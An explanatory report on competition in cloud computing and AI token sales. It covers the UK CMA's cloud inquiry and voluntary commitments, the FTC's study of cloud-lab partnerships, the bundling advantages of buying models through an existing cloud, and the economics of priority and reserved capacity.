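Under a committed-spend agreement, a customer promises to spend a minimum amount with a cloud in return for a discount. The CMA's *Appendix V* compares eligible spending with the commitment in every agreement with Microsoft or AWS that ended between 2017 and 2023. A customer that spends twice its commitment can move half its spending to a rival without losing the discount, while one that only just meets its commitment can move very little. The CMA decided that rivals could compete profitably against these agreements, and that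 the agreements in their current form therefore did not harm competition.

The CMA found that Microsoft's software licensing made AWS and Google, Azure's two main rivals, less competitive. They sometimes pay Microsoft more for products such as Windows Server than Microsoft charges some of its own cloud customers. Customers who already own Microsoft licences usually can't use them on AWS or Google Cloud.

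### AI in the 2025 decision

The CMA treated "accelerated compute", meaning AI chips and the services around them, as a market separate from ordinary rented computing. Few customers used it in 2025, and most of them were AI developers. All three hyperscalers were strong in this market, partly through their partnerships with labs, and other clouds were much weaker.

The CMA also found that AI played only a limited role in customers' choice of cloud. Most firms had chosen their cloud for other reasons and adopted AI later, so their cloud provider could then sell them models. The CMA expected AI to matter more over time. Its evidence predates the growth of the clouds' AI sales in 2026, so the finding may be out of date.

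*A Competition Policy for Cloud and AI* (2025), from the European think tank CERRE, argued that smaller clouds might have more scope to serve AI developers if those developers did less large-scale training and more fine-tuning and inference, because such work doesn't need the hyperscalers' huge data centres. DeepSeek's serving costs support the technical part of this argument. But AI developers are freer to choose a supplier than most customers, such as a bank or hospital with ten years of records on Azure.

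### Voluntary changes instead of binding rules

The inquiry group recommended that the CMA consider giving Microsoft and AWS "strategic market status" in cloud services, which would let the regulator impose binding rules on them. In March 2026 the CMA's board chose to negotiate instead. The CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026) sets out what the two companies offered UK customers:

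- Customers who leave, even for a single service, pay no egress fees for at least 180 days. The previous limit was 60 days at Microsoft and 90 at AWS.
- Customers who use several clouds pay no more than the cost of moving data between them.
- AWS and Microsoft connect their data centres directly to each other's and to Google's.

The Stack quoted Kip Meek, who had chaired the inquiry group, calling the decision "perfectly sensible and pragmatic". Simon Hansford of Civo, a smaller cloud, warned that voluntary commitments are difficult to enforce. Microsoft and AWS agreed to write the egress terms into UK contracts, so customers can at least enforce those, but the promises to make the clouds work better together are vaguer.

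*UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by October both companies had dropped the switching fees and begun connecting their data centres. The CMA still wanted them to make it easier to manage logins and permissions across clouds and to move applications from one cloud to another. In November it asked developers for evidence on both issues, and it plans another update in spring 2027. *Cloud providers lose switching fees in January 2027, ACM guidance says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that cloud providers in the EU must stop charging switching fees altogether on 12 January 2027.

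The CMA is pursuing the licensing problem through a separate investigation of Microsoft's business software. In October it proposed giving Microsoft strategic market status in business software, and *Proposed decision* (2026) sets a deadline of 13 February 2027 for a final decision. One early question would be whether customers can freely choose AI tools other than Copilot. Microsoft says its products are open and work with others. For many office workers this case matters more than egress fees, because they use whatever assistant comes with Word and Excel and never choose a token seller.

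### The US study of partnerships

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) looked at the clouds' relations with the labs rather than with their customers. In January 2025 its staff published a study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and of Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The FTC said the clouds had invested more than $20 billion in total.

The staff described several rights that the clouds had obtained with their investments, including shares in the labs' equity and revenue, a right to be consulted on some decisions, some forms of control, and exclusivity. The FTC warned that such partnerships could affect other companies' access to computing resources and engineers. *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025), a summary by the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, adds information sharing as a possible concern. A cloud that runs a lab's models may learn things that help it compete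 with that lab.

These were possible harms. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) states that its staff had not assessed whether anyone broke the law. Two commissioners partly dissented. The exclusivity concern has since weakened because OpenAI can now sell through any cloud. The concern about information remains, and Anthropic raises it in its prospectus.

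### Buying tokens from the existing cloud

Suppose an insurer keeps its claims records on AWS and wants a model to summarise them. It could send the records to an independent host or to Anthropic, or use Claude through Bedrock. Bedrock has four advantages, all unrelated to the quality of the model.

**Data location.** The insurer may have promised customers or regulators that records will stay in the UK. It has already checked where AWS stores them. If Bedrock runs the model in the same region, the insurer doesn't have to check a second company's data centres.

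Egress fees matter much less for sending requests to a model outside a firm's cloud than for moving a whole database. At an assumed 10 cents per gigabyte, moving 100 terabytes out of a cloud costs $10,000. The median coding-agent request, with 142,000 tokens of input, is only about 0.6 megabytes of text. Sending it to another company costs about 0.006 cents, or 4% of DeepSeek's off-peak price for answering it. At least for token sales, this supports the view in *Cloud Needs More than Fee Waivers to Be Competitive* (Hogg and Bulla, 2026) that abolishing egress fees is "benignly unproductive" and that the clouds' product bundles matter more.

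A new supplier has to pass a security review, and lawyers have to agree a contract. Engineers then have to set up permissions so that the model can read, for example, claims but not payroll. A firm that already uses AWS has most of these controls in place.

A firm that already pays AWS every month can add a model to the same bill, so a team can try one without a new purchase order.

**Committed spending.** Suppose the insurer has promised to spend $10 million with AWS this year but needs only $9.2 million of ordinary services. It must pay the other $800,000 anyway. If its agreement counts token purchases, the first $800,000 of tokens from AWS adds nothing to its costs, while buying the same tokens from an independent host at half the price would add $400,000. AWS loses this advantage once the insurer has met its commitment. The CMA concluded that rivals can compete against such agreements,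 but its conclusion covered cloud services in general. A host that sells only tokens has a harder time because it can't offer a discount on storage in return.

Approval and setup are mostly fixed costs, so their importance depends on how much the firm spends on tokens. If they come to $100,000 (an invented figure), a firm that moves to a cheaper seller of the same model recovers the money in this time:

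| Yearly token bill | New seller is 10% cheaper | New seller is 50% cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 10 years | 2 years |
| $1 million | 1 year | 10 weeks |
| $10 million | 5 weeks | 1 week |

Test-time compute weakens the clouds' hold on their customers. Longer answers can raise a customer's bill from $100,000 to $1 million, while the security review of a new supplier costs the same as before. A 10% saving is then worth $100,000 instead of $10,000, so a purchasing manager who used to ignore it will look into it.

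### How easily a programmer can leave

A firm can take years to change clouds, but it can switch to another host of the same open-weight model in minutes. Moving to a different model takes more work because the firm has to test its prompts again.

Agents are harder to move than chatbots. An agent that settles insurance claims needs access to databases, email and payment systems, and the firm may have defined all those permissions in AWS's own format. Managing such permissions across providers is the part of cloud computing that the CMA still considers too difficult. However, AWS and Microsoft have both adopted shared standards for connecting agents to their services. The CMA also expects AI coding agents, which run on models that the clouds sell, to reduce the engineering work of switching at least somewhat.

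Sales of Claude give some idea of how these forces balance. Nagle and Yue found it at the same price from Anthropic, Amazon and Google, so customers who buy it through a cloud are probably doing so for convenience or a discount on their wider cloud bill. In the first half of 2026, clouds brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue, and businesses that pay by use accounted for about 80%. Even if every cloud sale went to such a business, at least 40% of what these businesses spent went directly to Anthropic. The clouds' convenience matters a great deal, but their hold on this spending is far weaker than a switching rate below 1% would suggest.

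### Priority and reserved capacity

A customer who pays by the token normally shares chips with other customers, so its answers slow down or its requests fail when the service is busy. The clouds sell two ways to avoid this. The customer can pay more per token for a priority tier, which handles its requests faster. It can also reserve a fixed amount of throughput for a fixed payment, which it owes even if it doesn't use the capacity, much like a small minimum-payment contract.

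*Pricing Time, Not Just Tokens* (McDougall and Sankaralingam, 2026) reports that AWS sells a Priority Tier on Bedrock, while Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure OpenAI sell reserved capacity as "Provisioned Throughput". The labs also sell speed. Anthropic, for example, offered a "Fast Mode" for Claude Opus 4.6 that returned output of the same quality faster.

Suppose reserved capacity for 10 million tokens an hour costs $60 an hour, and the same tokens cost $10 per million on demand (invented figures). Reserved tokens cost $6 per million if the customer uses all of them, and the two options cost the same at 60% use. A firm that uses its full reservation for 40 hours a week and leaves it idle the rest of the time pays about $25 per million, mainly for the certainty of reserved capacity.

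McDougall and Sankaralingam treat speed as a separate good. In their model, the value of a task to a buyer is proportional to

x^α × y^β × (Lmax − L)^γ

Here x and y are the numbers of tokens read and written, L is the time the answer takes, Lmax is the longest the buyer can wait, and γ measures how much the buyer cares about spare time. The exponents α and β measure how much extra tokens add. The seller doesn't know any buyer's γ, but it can offer both fast, expensive hardware and slow, cheap hardware and let buyers choose. If the upgrade to fast hardware is worth 30 cents to an impatient buyer and 5 cents to a patient one, only the impatient buyer will pay 15 cents more for it.

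The researchers tested 105 configurations, using figures for Nvidia's H100 and B200 chips, and the sorting worked in 83% of them. When hardware was a large part of a request's value, selling two tiers earned 26% to 66% more profit than the best single tier. When requests were very valuable compared with the hardware, everyone chose the faster chips, so one tier was enough.

These profit estimates are for a single seller with no competitors. That assumption fits open-weight hosting poorly, because rivals would undercut an expensive fast tier. It fits Claude or GPT-6 better, since only a few companies sell them. The results come from a calibrated model, without data on what customers paid. Sankaralingam also works at Nvidia, which profits when buyers want faster chips.

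### Have the clouds become more reliable than their rivals?

The Georgian team predicted in early 2025 that longer reasoning would make reliability an advantage for clouds. Priority and reserved tiers show that some customers will pay for reliability, but not that the hyperscalers provide more of it than their competitors.

At the speeds listed for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in October 2026, a 20,000-token answer would take under two minutes at the neocloud CoreWeave and more than 14 minutes at Relace. None of the cheaper hosts was a hyperscaler, so the comparison shows only that customers can get fast answers without one.

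There is less evidence on failures. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AWS, GCP, and Microsoft Azure Serve the Growing Demand* cites the research firm Omdia's praise for AWS's day-to-day operations, but this is an analyst's judgement, not a measured failure rate. The chip shortage has limited what the clouds can promise, because a cloud that guarantees capacity to one customer has less for the rest.

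Failed requests matter more for agents. If 1% of requests fail at random, a single question has a 1% chance of failing, but a 43-turn coding session has a 35% chance of at least one failure. Cutting the failure rate to 0.1% reduces the session's chance to about 4%.

A customer can get a similar improvement by using two ordinary hosts. If each fails 1% of the time, independently, and the program tries the second whenever the first fails, both fail only once in 10,000 requests. The chance of an interrupted session falls to 0.4%. Real failures are less independent, particularly if both hosts rent from the same data centre or demand for a popular new model overloads every host at once. Still, the CMA makes a similar point about clouds generally, that customers who can use several are better protected when one fails. A customer who wants reliability has at least as much reason to use two sellers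 as to pay one hyperscaler for a guarantee.

### What long reasoning does to the value of speed

McDougall and Sankaralingam describe the output of reasoning models as insensitive to delay, but under their formula this depends on the deadline. Suppose slow hardware takes 24 seconds to write 500 tokens or 16 minutes to write 20,000, and fast hardware takes an eighth of the time. The last two columns show how much the faster hardware adds to the value of a task for a patient buyer (γ = 0.1) and an impatient one (γ = 0.4). All these figures are illustrative.

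| Task | Gain for a patient buyer | Gain for an impatient buyer |
|---|---|---|
| 500 tokens, needed within 20 minutes | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| 20,000 tokens, needed within 20 minutes | 16% | 83% |
| 20,000 tokens, needed within 10 hours | 0.2% | 1.0% |

Speed matters much more when answers get longer but the deadline stays the same, as when a programmer is waiting for an agent before a meeting. It hardly matters when the work moves into the background with a later deadline. An insurer that checks claims overnight, for example, can use the cheapest host that will finish by morning.

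Work that doesn't need to run quickly may still need guaranteed capacity. The overnight job can wait an hour for chips, but it fails if none become free all night, so its owner may want a reservation during a shortage. Background work also lowers the cost per token of reserved capacity. In the earlier example, a firm that fills its capacity at night as well as during office hours pays close to $6 per million tokens instead of $25.

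The same mix of work helps the seller. A cloud can charge priority prices for its chips during the day and sell the night hours cheaply for long reasoning, but only if it has customers for both. A hyperscaler already has them, while a small host that serves mostly programmers in one time zone has to find customers for the night hours.
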